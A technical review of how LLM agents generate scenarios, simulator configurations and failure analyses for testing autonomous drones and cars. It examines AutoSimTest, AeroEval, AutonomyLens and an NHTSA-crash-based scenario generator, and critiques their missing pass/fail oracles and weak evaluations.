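# Using LLM agents to generate test scenarios and simulation configurations for autonomous vehicles and drones

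## How simulation testing works and where language models enter it

Much of the testing of software for autonomous cars and drones happens in simulation. A simulator computes a virtual street or forest, sends the software the sensor readings it would get there, and moves the virtual vehicle as the software commands. Engineers call the software being tested the "system under test" and the simulated vehicle it controls the "ego vehicle". The usual argument for simulation is that road testing would take too much driving. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the road mileage traditionally needed to validate an automated car in the billions of miles. Testers therefore pick scenarios that seem likely to reveal something about the software. Each scenario describes a place, the conditions, the other actors and a task.

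Someone has to invent these scenarios, write the simulator's files and read the logs. Since about 2023, researchers have given parts of this work to large language models (LLMs), and increasingly to LLM agents. An LLM agent is a program that gives an LLM a role, data and often tools, and uses its output to drive the next step of a process. These agents can generate many tests, but the tests' value is harder to judge when nobody has established what counts as a failure or why it happened.

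### From a task to a verdict

Zhao and colleagues divide the testing of automated driving into six stages. The same stages apply to testing a drone that has to follow a walker through trees in wind.

Testing begins with a scenario source, such as logs of earlier flights, accident reports, or an experienced pilot's suspicion that drones lose people behind trunks. Generation turns this material into scenarios that a simulator can load. For the drone, a scenario needs a wood, a path for the walker, wind, a model of the drone with its camera, and a mission. The simulation configuration is the set of files and settings that make a particular simulator produce all this. A scenario database stores the scenarios for reuse. Selection follows, because a team can rarely run every stored scenario. During execution, the simulator runs each chosen scenario with the flight software connected and writes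 a trace, a time-stamped record of the vehicle's state and, ideally, of its surroundings. Assessment then checks the trace against an oracle, the rule that decides whether a run passed or failed. For the drone, the rule might be that it never comes within 1.5 metres of a tree and never loses the walker for more than five seconds.

The scheme has no stage for choosing that rule, so a team could complete all six stages and have a very detailed simulated wood without having decided what the drone must not do. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) makes the choice a separate step, alongside the collection of scenarios, and reserves the term "test case" for a scenario together with its pass/fail criteria. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, also requires every test case specification to include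 the expected behaviour and the acceptable variations from it, according to the summary in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018).

### One scenario at three levels

Menzel and colleagues also proposed the vocabulary that most of the field now uses to describe how detailed a scenario is. They did so because one notation cannot serve both safety experts, who discuss hazards in ordinary language, and simulators, which need a value for every quantity.

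A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a drone follows a walker along a path through a wood in moderate wind." A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to one value from its range, so that a simulator can run it.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario A | Concrete scenario B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
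| Wind speed (km/h) | 4 to 8 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Gap between trunks (m) | 3 to 8 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.8 to 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Following distance (m) | 4 to 10 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The wind range comes from *StellaUAV*, a tool for testing drones, which classes it as "moderate" (Schmidt and Pretschner, 2022); the other numbers are only illustrative. A sailor would consider 4 to 8 km/h very little wind. Schmidt and Pretschner point out that such categories depend on the system under test, so someone has to set the ranges by hand for each kind of drone.

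A logical scenario with n parameters and ranges V₁ to Vₙ spans the space V₁ × … × Vₙ, and a concrete scenario is one point in it. Ten values for each of the four parameters above give 10,000 concrete scenarios, which would take one simulator about a week at a minute per run. A coarser grid saves time but can miss failures between the sampled points. Testers often assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters causes a small change in behaviour, so that one run can represent similar scenarios. Neurohr and colleagues doubt that this holds for vehicles that use machine learning for perception, since tiny changes in an image can change what a neural network recognises.

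Each step down the levels also requires decisions that the sentence left open. For example, "through a wood" doesn't specify how thick the trunks are or whether the walker ever leaves the path. When an LLM translates a sentence into a configuration, it makes these decisions too.

### What the tests run on

For cars, the most important simulators here are CARLA, SUMO and CommonRoad. CARLA renders streets in three dimensions and simulates cameras and other sensors, so it can test a car's perception as well as its planning. SUMO computes traffic over a whole road network. CommonRoad supplies motion-planning problems that represent the road and other vehicles as geometry, without camera images. Zhao and colleagues found CARLA in 15 of the studies they reviewed and SUMO in 5. CARLA is still under development, and the newest release listed on its site as of April 2026 dates from September 2025.

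Simulations also differ in whether traffic is reactive, meaning that simulated road users respond to the ego vehicle. If the other cars only replay a recording, one of them may drive into an ego vehicle that brakes earlier than the recorded driver did. That collision results from the replay and may not indicate a fault in the driving software.

Drone testing usually centres on an autopilot, the software that keeps the aircraft stable and flies it along its route. The two common open-source autopilots are PX4 and ArduPilot. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes both as actively maintained. In software-in-the-loop simulation, the autopilot's code runs on an ordinary computer, receives sensor data from the simulator and sends back motor commands. Jiang and colleagues place this stage before tests with the real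 flight controller, flights in a netted or other controlled space, and flights in the open.

AirSim, the simulator they recommend for it, is no longer maintained. Microsoft Research created it in 2017 on the Unreal game engine, which gives it realistic graphics. DroneDJ's *Microsoft launches drone simulation software Project AirSim* (2022) reported its retirement in July 2022, and Microsoft Research's *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform* page confirms that the code remains available but will get no further updates. It has an open-source successor called Project AirSim. Jiang and colleagues still built their 2025 guide on the old version because of its visual realism and flexible programming interface. In their experience, AirSim and the older simulator Gazebo are poor at modeling interactions between several actors, including pedestrians, so the walker may well be the least realistic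 part of the drone example.

### Scenarios before language models

The oldest way to get scenarios is to have experts write them, based on laws, specifications and their own sense of what goes wrong. A hand-written scenario has a known purpose, and other experts can read it and object. According to Neurohr and colleagues, however, experts lack the combinatorial power to go through an open world exhaustively, and they cannot guarantee that their list is complete.

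Testers can instead build scenarios from recorded traffic. They extract situations from measured drives, fit probability distributions to speeds and gaps, and sample new concrete scenarios from those distributions. The results resemble the situations vehicles meet on the road and occur about as often. This supports a safety argument only if the more likely scenarios are also the more relevant ones, which is often untrue because an unlikely combination of values can end in a crash. Data from one motorway also may not represent another.

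Search goes after the failures directly. It needs a number that measures how close a run came to going wrong, and an optimisation algorithm that keeps adjusting the parameters to push that number in the bad direction. Schmidt and Pretschner's tool computes, for a concrete scenario cs,

f(cs) = min over t of [ d(cs, t) − s(cs, t) ]

where d is the drone's distance to the nearest obstacle at time t and s is the required safety distance. With s at 1.5 metres and a closest approach of 1.2 metres, f is −0.3, and any negative value means a violation. The same formula thus steers the search and serves as the oracle. Because results of earlier runs shape the next scenarios, search is a feedback loop. Fuzzing is a close relative that relies more on chance: a program produces large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs, often keeping the ones that provoked something unusual and altering them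 again.

Search is good at finding rare failures that no expert thought of and no recording contains, but it finds only what is measured by the number it optimizes. Neurohr and colleagues add that search can reveal only dangers that the scenario's parameters influence and the simulator computes accurately. If wind is not among the parameters, no algorithm will find the gust that pushes the drone into a branch. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. Schmidt and Pretschner found that results from different algorithms differed by as much as 20%, and that a combination of algorithms uncovered violations in a logical scenario that had appeared safe when searched with one widely used algorithm.

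Much of this research on drones uses Aerialist, a test bench for PX4 that Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella introduced in *Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist* (2024). The user writes one text file with the drone's settings, the environment (obstacles, wind), the commands to send during the flight and, optionally, the expected behavior. Aerialist then builds the simulated world, starts the autopilot, sends the commands, monitors the flight and collects the log. Making the expected behavior optional is sensible in a general tool, but it means a file can be complete without a test oracle.

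The Aerialist experiments show how much computing time a search can take. The program started from an easy obstacle layout and shifted one obstacle step by step, trying about 50 placements. It simulated the flight 10 times for each placement because tests can be flaky, meaning the same test can pass in one run and fail in the next. The whole search was also run 10 times. The resulting 5,000 simulations took about two days on the team's computing cluster and would have taken an estimated 20 days on a single machine.

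Aerialist is also used for an annual competition between programs that generate drone tests. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition. Each program received a fixed mission and could place up to four boxes in the drone's way. A test succeeded if the drone crashed or came within 1.5 metres of a box, and closer passes earned more points, up to five for less than 25 centimetres. A wall that made the mission impossible did not count. Each program could simulate 200 tests for each of six missions, and the organisers reran up to 20 of its reported tests per mission, five times each. The score favoured tests with few obstacles and short flights and penalised near-duplicates.

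| Program | Approach | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WOGAN-UAV | Generative neural network, trained during the search | 53.69 |
| TUMB | Tree search over obstacle placements | 52.00 |
| CAMBA | Mutation, guided by earlier flight logs | 41.11 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | Search for diverse failures | 21.31 |
| AmbieGen | Evolutionary search with an approximate model | 18.47 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | Greedy search | 9.67 |
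| TAIiST | LLM | 5.81 |

The only entry that used an LLM came last, although it scored on five of the six missions and the baseline scored on only three. This is weak evidence about LLMs in general, because it comes from one program from early 2024 and the task suited the other entries. The boxes stand on the ground, so each has six free numbers (length, width, height, two coordinates and a rotation). Generating a test therefore means choosing at most 24 numbers to minimise a distance, and the knowledge of the world that an LLM might bring hardly helps with that.

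The competition has continued in 2025 and 2026, and contestants are still looking for search methods that need less computation. The entry in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) screens layouts in a simplified simulator that runs about ten times faster, then confirms the promising ones in the full simulator. The goal in the 2026 call from ICST, a software testing conference and one of the two hosts, is still to find a layout of objects that makes PX4 crash or stray far from its path.

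### What a language model can take over

Zhao and colleagues found uses of LLMs in five of the six stages. In the source stage, researchers use them to label recordings, retrieve scenes that match a one-sentence description, and help with hazard analysis. At Qualcomm, an LLM helped identify 20% more hazardous scenarios for an emergency braking function than manual methods did.

LLMs do more of the generation in some systems than in others. At the least, the LLM only turns a user's request into structured fields, and conventional code builds the scenario from them. At the most, it writes the complete file that the simulator runs. Many systems fall in between. Some have the LLM fill in a template, and others use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches relevant documents, such as working code snippets, and adds them to the prompt.

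For selection, LLMs have judged whether a scenario looks realistic enough to be worth running. During execution, they repair files. In one system, GPT-4 read SUMO's error messages and changed the configuration until the simulator accepted it. For assessment, Zhao and colleagues discuss three works. One uses an LLM to summarise traffic statistics from SUMO, another to explain real accidents to lawyers, and the third to grade how intelligently a car drives. None of the three uses an LLM to find the defect behind a failed test. Zhao and colleagues found no work that uses LLMs for the scenario database.

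*Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) is a broader survey that also covers models for images and video. Of its 345 papers, 93 deal with generating scenarios and 56 with analysing them; the rest cover datasets, simulators and other topics. The imbalance is greater for LLMs alone, where the survey's tables list 21 works on generation and 6 on analysis. Even these counts overstate the work on later stages of testing, because "analysis" here means judging how risky or realistic a scenario is, or what is happening in it. The six works answer questions about traffic scenes, reason about them, spot anomalies, rate realism or danger, and classify driving styles, but none explains why a driving system failed.

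Industry use follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Zhao and colleagues list nine organisations that use LLMs in scenario-based testing. Most use them to write scenario files or automate test runs, and none uses them for assessment.

Gao and colleagues' search ended in May 2025, and most of the LLMs in both surveys are GPT-4 or its contemporaries, so some of the complaints are dated. Zhao and colleagues report invalid scenario syntax and different configurations from an identical prompt, but these findings are weak evidence about newer models. Newer models don't by themselves fix the neglect of assessment, because it reflects what researchers chose to work on. They probably favored generation partly because its success is easy to measure by whether the simulator accepts the file.

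### Why a working scenario may test nothing

A scenario is executable if the simulator accepts and runs it, but an executable scenario may not test what it was meant to test. Suppose an LLM has written concrete scenario B from the table above, and it runs without an error message. The drone takes off behind the walker. Three seconds later the walker passes behind a trunk, the drone loses track, and it hovers over the clearing for the remaining two minutes, never closer than 12 metres to a tree. The oracle checks only for collisions, so the run counts as a pass even though it never tested whether the drone can follow someone between trees. A typing error can also produce a misleading pass. If the configuration stores the wind under a name that the simulator ignores, the drone flies in still air, but the report lists a pass in 7.8 km/h wind.

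A scenario can also be impossible to pass. If a trunk stands one metre from the take-off point, every drone fails the 1.5-metre rule before its motors start. Schmidt and Pretschner guard against such cases by capping the speed of moving obstacles and keeping them away from the start and landing areas, on the grounds that software can't be blamed for a violation it couldn't avoid.

Structured failure analysis closes these gaps in four steps. First, the tester states which failure is sought, such as the drone hitting a tree while it follows a turning walker. Second, the tester defines an oracle for that failure. Third, the tester bases the verdict on evidence in the trace, which must show that the walker turned, that the drone was following at that moment, and where the tree stood. Fourth, somebody checks the proposed cause, for example by changing only the suspected factor and running the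 scenario again. Flaky tests need many runs with and without the change, since a single changed outcome may be chance. The drone competition supplies a failure (flying too close to an obstacle), an oracle (1.5 metres) and evidence (the logged flight path), but leaves PX4's developers to find the cause.

A plausible story is most easily mistaken for a finding when it explains the cause of a failure. The root cause of a collision is the defect or interaction that produced it. Jiang and colleagues tested a drone that lands on a visual marker, and in some simulated flights it tried to fly through foliage that it had temporarily failed to detect. They list this as a weakness of the path planner, but one could just as well blame the perception software, because a planner can hardly steer around leaves that are missing from its map. Rerunning the flight and giving the planner the true position of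 every branch would help to decide. If the drone then flies around the tree, the planner can avoid it when given correct positions, and the missed detection made the difference. If the drone still hits the tree, the planner has a problem of its own.

The literature uses "analysis" for two different activities, one before a test run and one after it. Before a run, hazard analysis or a risk rating determines what to look for and produces a hypothesis, such as that a drone may lose sight of people behind tree trunks. Analysis after a run must explain what happened in the recorded trace. An LLM can write a fluent paragraph for either purpose, and the two can look much alike. AutoSimTest, a system of agents that prepare and analyse drone simulations, uses LLMs both before and after the run.

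## AutoSimTest: agents that prepare and analyse drone simulations

*LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSimTest, which was built partly to help developers test situations they would not think of. One example is a real crash in which a drone was following a person on an electric scooter through the woods, started tracking a dog that crossed the path, and flew into a tree. A developer who had thought of the dog would still have had to model the woods, write the mission and search a log with hundreds of parameters for the mistake. AutoSimTest divides this work among four LLM agents, with a human check after the first.

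### From past incidents to a flight report

A developer first types what the tests should cover, which can be as narrow as a vision model in fog or as broad as navigation in general. The scenario agent, prompted to act as a test engineer, then uses RAG to fetch related cases from a collection of 205 drone incidents. The table shows the collection's size in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Source | Incidents | Tokens | Tokens per incident |
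| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK air accident investigation reports | 81 | 6,280 | 78 |
| Wikipedia's list of drone incidents | 74 | 1,203 | 16 |
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | 50 | 11,316 | 226 |

A current model could read all 18,800 tokens in one prompt, so retrieval would hardly be necessary. Sixteen tokens are enough to say that a drone hit a building, but not how its software behaved in the seconds before. The incidents can therefore suggest what kinds of things go wrong, but most probably can't point to a particular weakness in the software. The sources don't include Reddit, where a video of the scooter crash appeared.

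The agent uses the request and the incidents to write a "scenario blueprint" that describes the environment, the mission and the properties to test. For a request about tracking a missing person, it described a dense forest with uneven ground, fallen logs, wildlife, fog and light rain. The drone's mission was to find a hiker by flying search patterns while avoiding obstacles. The test properties included detection accuracy, "obstacle avoidance efficiency", flight stability and mission completion time.

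A developer, tester or safety engineer first reviews the blueprint and can send it back with comments such as "increase the mission complexity". Two more agents then turn the approved text into files. The mission agent writes the commands for the system under test, such as take-off, waypoints, altitudes and speeds. The environment agent writes the simulator's settings, including the weather, the type of drone and its starting position.

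A validator checks both files for faulty formatting, missing fields and values outside a permitted range. It is a conventional program that applies rules written by the developers. If it finds an error, it sends the details to the agent responsible, which rewrites the file. This is a sensible way to use an LLM, since its formatting mistakes are easy to detect and usually easy to repair.

After the flight, the analytics agent examines messages logged by the system under test, such as "Moving to the next waypoint", and sensor readings logged over time by the autopilot. It first chooses which of the hundreds of logged parameters to look at. To help it choose, Duvvuru and colleagues compiled descriptions of the parameters in PX4 and ArduPilot, using a script to extract the PX4 descriptions from comments in the source code. The agent plots the chosen parameters, and a vision model (one that accepts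 images as well as text) reads the plots. The agent can write a report on the test properties by itself or answer a developer's questions about the flight.

The choice of parameters matters because a developer who reads only the report won't see a problem in a signal that the agent never plotted. Some questions are also easier to answer from the log than from a plot. A vision model may notice that a curve suddenly goes flat, but a program can check whether the drone ever tilted by more than 30 degrees by looking up the largest tilt in the log.

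### A city in strong wind

One of the paper's examples is a surveillance mission over a city in a wind of 15 m/s (54 km/h), a near gale on the Beaufort scale. The validator's rules allow this wind, since their limit is 50 mph (about 22 m/s). They also limit altitude to 400 feet (about 122 metres). A sample mission in the paper would pass that rule, since its first command sends the drone to 50 metres.

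These rules catch absurd values but can miss wrong values that are plausible. If the blueprint specifies a wind speed of 15 m/s and the environment agent writes 1.5, the file still passes. Limits on individual values also don't rule out bad combinations. The sample mission sets a cruising speed of 15 m/s. Holding that ground speed against a 15 m/s headwind would require an airspeed of 30 m/s, which many small quadcopters can't reach.

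The sample settings file for AirSim may not set the wind at all. It gives the wind as "WindSpeed" and "WindDirection" inside a block called "Weather", but Cosys-Lab's *Cosys-AirSim Settings*, the documentation of a later offshoot of AirSim, lists no such fields. There, wind is a single entry with three components in metres per second, and any setting missing from the file takes its default value, which for wind is zero. A simulator of this kind might therefore fly the drone in still air, or it might reject the file because the vehicle type, "Quadrotor", is not among the listed types either. Duvvuru and colleagues may well have had another program translate the file first, since they designed AutoSimTest to work with several simulators. But a rule that limits the wind to 50 mph would not reveal the problem, because the wind speed written in the file is within that limit.

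The two printed samples also give different locations for the drone. The settings place its home near Seattle, at the coordinates that Cosys-Lab gives as the simulator's default, while the mission starts in Zurich. The samples may come from different scenarios. If they belong to the same one, a validator that checked each file separately would miss the mismatch.

Suppose all of this works and the drone flies its rounds in a 15 m/s wind to test the property "flight stability in wind". The log records that the drone drifted up to three metres from its planned path and tilted by as much as 25 degrees. One engineer might call this impressive for a near gale, while another might say that three metres is far too much between buildings. The property has no threshold to settle the disagreement, so the run produces a description of the flight but no verdict. "Never more than two metres from the planned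 path" would be an oracle, and this flight would fail it. Two metres is only an illustrative limit, and somebody who knows the drone and the city would have to choose the real one. The human reviewer could add it to the blueprint, but AutoSimTest doesn't require this, and the properties in the forest example have no thresholds either.

Other work on drones does set such criteria. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), LLMs fly simulated drones, and each mission has its own assertions about the altitude or position the drone must reach or the commands the system must reject. A program checks these assertions against independently recorded flight data and never counts the LLM's own report as evidence. However, reaching an altitude of 50 metres is easier to define than flying stably.

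### What the evaluation measured

Duvvuru and colleagues had the scenario agent write 25 scenarios for five uses of drones, and two of the authors judged all 25 relevant. They may have been biased, since they helped build the system. Relevance is also an easy standard to meet, because a scenario about wind in a city is relevant to city surveillance even if it never makes a drone fail.

To measure variety, they used Jaccard similarity, which for two sets A and B is

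J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of elements the sets share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. For texts, the elements are usually words. The scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.54. If two scenarios contain 100 different words each, they share 39 of them at a score of 0.24 and 70 at a score of 0.54. The lower scores do suggest that the agent was not simply repeating itself. But "strong gusts between tower blocks" and "turbulence near high-rise buildings" have no words in common and ask for nearly the same test, whereas changing one number in a scenario can turn a safe flight into a crash and leave the wording almost untouched.

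Duvvuru and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios had a "similar flavor", which fits the suspicion that word counts don't measure the kind of variety a tester needs.

The mission and environment scripts were all valid. Another LLM scored the retrieval step. Its scores can indicate whether the retrieved incidents suit the request and whether the agent used them, but not whether they led to a better test. The most important gap in the evaluation, for a testing tool, is that none of the results shows that a generated scenario exposed a previously unknown defect in PX4, ArduPilot or anything else.

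The analytics agent had a more demanding test. Duvvuru and colleagues injected seven sensor faults into simulated flights and asked the agent about them, and it detected all seven. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate extends down to about 59%. A larger problem is that every log contained a fault and the questions concerned the faulty sensor, so a program that answered "yes, this sensor is faulty" to every question would also have scored seven out of seven.

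The experiment therefore can't give a false-alarm rate, which a developer would need before using the agent on ordinary flights. If 5 flights out of 100 contain a fault, an agent that finds all 5 but also raises an alarm on a fifth of the healthy flights produces 24 alarms, 19 of them false. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), a study of logic flaws in drone autopilots, an LLM checks before each test whether the test could plausibly distinguish the suspected bug from a normal run. For AutoSimTest's automatic report, the agent is instead prompted to "explain how the test properties are affected", wording that implies they are affected.

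At least one of the seven faults may also have been easier to find than a real one. PX4's guide to simulating faults, *System Failure Injection*, gives "failure airspeed off" as the console command for switching off the airspeed sensor, and a report by the analytics agent quotes an "airspeed off" warning. The agent may have found this fault from a message produced by the command that caused it, rather than from the sensor data. A sensor that breaks in flight doesn't produce this message. The guide also warns that PX4 may accept a fault command that the simulator can't carry out, so such a message doesn't prove that the sensor failed.

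The agent also has to distinguish a fault in the log from a failure of the software. PX4 can simulate a nearly empty battery to trigger the autopilot's low-battery response. If the drone then returns home as configured, the log contains an injected fault, but the software has passed the test. An agent that reports only "battery problem detected" doesn't make clear whether the software failed. In all seven cases the experimenters knew the cause because they had put it there, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would do when several causes are plausible.

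Duvvuru and colleagues also interviewed four drone developers. Interviews can show whether developers find the reports understandable and would want such a tool, but four opinions can't establish that it saves time or leads to the right diagnosis.

The models were small ones from 2024, including a version of Llama 3. Current models would probably write more varied scenarios and read the plots better, so the evaluation is a poor guide to what AutoSimTest's design could do today. Even with better models, the experiment would still need healthy logs and scenarios with thresholds.

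### What the simulator cannot show

The simulator can produce only what programmers have built into it, so it can't reproduce every scenario described in a blueprint. Duvvuru and colleagues give the example of a drowning person, whose movements their simulator can't reproduce. The environment agent has no setting for these movements, so the settings file omits them. A drone may then pass the test by finding a motionless figure in the simulated water, although the developer wanted to know whether it recognises someone who is struggling. Jiang and colleagues likewise conclude that the limits of current simulators restrict what such tests can show.

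Wind in a city is a less obvious example. Cosys-Lab's documented settings use one wind vector for the whole world. Real wind accelerates in the gaps between buildings and swirls behind them, so a drone that copes with a steady 15 m/s may still hit a wall when it flies out from behind a tower. *SADE-SIM* (Vadnala, Parzianello and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with AutoSimTest, divides the air into small cells and gives each its own wind vector, which a fluid dynamics program calculates from the surroundings. It also uses real terrain and models how buildings block and reflect satellite positioning signals. However, its case study concerns 32 drones that request permission to enter a restricted zone, so it mainly tests airspace management.

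### Valid scripts and correct flights

AutoSimTest's validator can establish that a mission file is well formed, but not that the drone will fly the mission the developer asked for. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) provides newer evidence on that second question. An LLM writes a Python program that flies the drone, and AeroEval checks the program before anyone tries it on a real aircraft. The main experiment covers deliveries, farm surveys, cable and radio tower inspections, and missions in which the drone searches for a target and follows it.

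AeroEval first checks the code. A parser looks for syntax errors, another check compares the commands with those the drone's platform offers, and an LLM judges whether the program does what the user requested. These checks go further than checking ranges and formats. Programs that pass then run in the Gazebo simulator, and an LLM judges the recorded flight. If a program fails at any point, the generator receives a diagnosis and tries again, with up to 15 attempts per run.

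Of 293 programs, 151 passed the code checks, but 103 of those failed the flight check, leaving 48 that passed the whole process. When Astu and colleagues ran the system without its flight check, delivery programs took the direct path and hit a building in 8 of 10 runs, and farm surveys began at the wrong edge of the field in all 10. Limits on wind and altitude would not have caught either mistake.

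The figure of 48 out of 293 understates how well the generator does on an average mission, because difficult missions led to more attempts. Radio tower inspection accounts for 128 of the programs and 64 of the 103 that failed after the code checks. Cable inspection and the search missions had no such failures. AeroEval's programs also contain more logic than a list of waypoints, so their failure rate doesn't apply to AutoSimTest.

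In AutoSimTest, the same kind of mistake would cause a different problem, because the mission is part of the test. Suppose the mission agent plans a straight path through a building and the drone, which has no obstacle avoidance, follows it. The log would show a crash, and the developer would look for a defect in software that had correctly followed the mission file.

With AeroEval, the number of successful runs rose from 17 of 50 to 44 of 50. The comparison favours AeroEval, since the original generator had only one attempt per run. Also, a run counted as successful if AeroEval's own checks accepted the program, and the flight check, which uses an LLM, makes mistakes. Astu and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of experts on 15 flights. The LLM accepted all three flights that the experts considered good, but also three of the 12 they rejected, so half of the flights it accepted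 were bad. The sample is too small and has too many bad flights to apply this proportion to the 44 successes, but some of those were probably wrongly accepted too. Astu and colleagues conclude that the LLM can't serve as the only safeguard.

Some of these errors may be avoidable. The LLM receives the flight path as coordinates but the obstacles as a description in words, and it has to infer whether the drone kept its distance. Schmidt and Pretschner's formula would calculate this if given the obstacles' coordinates and a safety distance. For 20 simpler navigation tasks, AeroEval does use a numerical check, requiring each recorded waypoint to lie within two metres of a reference path. The number of successful tasks in this group rose from 11 to 19.

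These experiments mostly used o3-mini, a model from early 2025. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the original generator succeeded in 21 of 50 runs instead of 17, and AeroEval in 47 instead of 44. These small differences could be chance, so using an old model doesn't seem to be the only reason that plausible programs fail to produce correct flights.

### AutonomyLens, the successor design

*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with AutoSimTest, proposes a design that would address some of AutoSimTest's weaknesses. The paper describes the work as early-stage and reports no experiment, so readers can't judge how well the design works.

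AutonomyLens stores each scenario as a structured file that developers can review, reuse and version, instead of passing text from agent to agent. This "scenario artifact" records the objectives, the environment, the moving actors and the "stressors", such as gusts or leaves that hide the target. An LLM may draft the artifact, but a developer has to review it. Another LLM agent then translates it for a particular simulator and controls details such as random seeds so that developers can compare runs.

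Each run produces a "scenario trace", which records the state of the environment alongside the drone's data at every moment. AutoSimTest's analytics agent works from the drone software's logs, which show a gust only through its effects. If the trace records the wind the simulator applied, a misnamed wind setting is easy to spot because the recorded wind stays at zero for the whole flight. A developer could also use the trace to check whether the drone lost its target before or after a gust arrived.

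Agrawal and colleagues want the LLM that analyses a run to cite the time windows, events and signals behind each explanation. It should then propose "counterfactual" scenarios, variants of the run that test the explanation. In their example, a drone searching for a missing person in a forested canyon loses the person near dense foliage, just as gusts hit and satellite positioning deteriorates. They suggest follow-up tests with stronger gusts, a different path for the person, or positioning that deteriorates earlier.

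These tests would show where else the drone fails, but they are not the best way to find out why it failed the first time. If stronger gusts make it lose the person again, the foliage or the poor positioning may still be the cause. Finding the cause requires runs with a suspected factor removed, such as the same flight in calm air. Testing every combination of the three factors takes eight scenarios, or 80 runs at ten repetitions each. That is manageable for one failure but harder for many.

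The scenario artifact also still lacks an oracle. Pass/fail criteria are not among the four things it records, even though Agrawal and colleagues criticise existing simulators for not supporting oracle definitions. They say their goal is a growing body of evidence, not a pass/fail label. A single label does give little information about a long flight in changing wind, but engineers can't tell from the evidence whether the drone met the requirement unless there is a limit on how long it may lose sight of the person.

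The AutoSimTest paper names several open concerns. The trace needs a fixed meaning, because the same reading can have different causes depending on the flight mode and mission phase, and a software update may change what a signal stands for. LLMs can also invent explanations, or settle on one cause when there were several, so they should state their uncertainty and offer alternatives where the evidence is ambiguous. Finally, the system has to decide which test to run next on a limited budget and when to stop, or the feedback loop will keep using computing time without reaching a conclusion.

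The last concern is how to evaluate such a system. Agrawal and colleagues propose measuring how long developers take to reach a diagnosis, whether results are reproducible and whether the follow-up tests are useful. They also call for shared benchmarks that pair each scenario with the evidence and diagnosis it should produce. The only figure they offer so far is an estimate, from their initial interviews with practitioners, that automation could reduce validation effort by 50% to 80%.

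## Turning crash records into driving scenarios

AutoSimTest draws scenario ideas from brief accounts of drone incidents. Testers of automated cars have more records to draw on, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes of vehicles that were driving themselves. A scenario based on one of these crashes is hard to dismiss as far-fetched. The reports also include circumstances that standard tests leave out, such as cones that narrow a lane at a work zone, and they can reveal defects. According to NHTSA, one reported crash of a prototype led to a recall of its driving software.

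However, the records describe a crash from the outside. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields of the form that companies used until June 2025. Companies picked a road type, the weather and a movement for each vehicle, such as "Making Left Turn". They gave one speed for their own vehicle and none for the other, and described the crash in up to 4,000 characters of text. The form had no fields for the vehicles' second-by-second positions, when either braked, or what the driving software had detected and planned. A reader can learn, for example, that a car turned left into the path of a van, but usually not whether the car's software overlooked the van, misjudged its speed, or detected it correctly and turned anyway.

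Even the text may be missing, since companies can claim it is confidential. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses or details of signal timing because they would mean more work for companies. The rules in force since June 2025 also leave out many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car.

### Twenty scenarios for MetaDrive

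*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) turns these records into tests for MetaDrive, a driving simulator. A record's categories define a "scenario template", which consists of the road type, the movement of each vehicle and whether there was a work zone. Its text supplies details, such as who pulled out in front of whom.

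The simulator's limits affect which crash records are used. Parashar and Fan started with 2,295 crashes, of which 1,911 had a readable narrative. They kept only the crashes in which the vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, which left 235. This excluded crashes in which a vehicle was changing lanes, reversing or standing still, and those in which a pedestrian was crossing the road.

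Of the 235 crashes, 104 share one template, in which two vehicles go straight at an intersection with no work zone. Twenty records drawn at random would include about nine of these. Parashar and Fan therefore sorted the records into 20 clusters by template and narrative similarity, and generated one scenario per cluster. The clusters cover 11 of the 14 templates found in the data.

Three LLM agents, all running GPT-5.2, then produce the scenario. The first is called the paraphrasing agent, but it is prompted to create a new scenario, with real crashes as examples. Its prompt also lists what the simulator can do: set starting positions and speeds, scatter cones, and make the other car follow its path, brake suddenly, or accelerate and then brake. The prompt excludes head-on and rear-end collisions.

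For one cluster, the records contained no usable account, so the agent made up a scenario in which a car enters an intersection against its signal, speeds up and then brakes hard in the middle. The same accelerate-then-brake manoeuvre appears in four of the 20 narratives, probably because the simulator supports it rather than because drivers do it that often.

The second agent converts the narrative and template into a settings file with the map type, the ego vehicle's target speed, the density of background traffic, and the other car's starting position and behaviour. After a run, the third agent receives the smallest gap between the vehicles and the time it occurred. It then adjusts speeds and positions to provoke a collision or odd behaviour, such as abrupt braking. A gap below two metres counts as a collision, and the agent is prompted to avoid collisions at the very start or end of a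 run.

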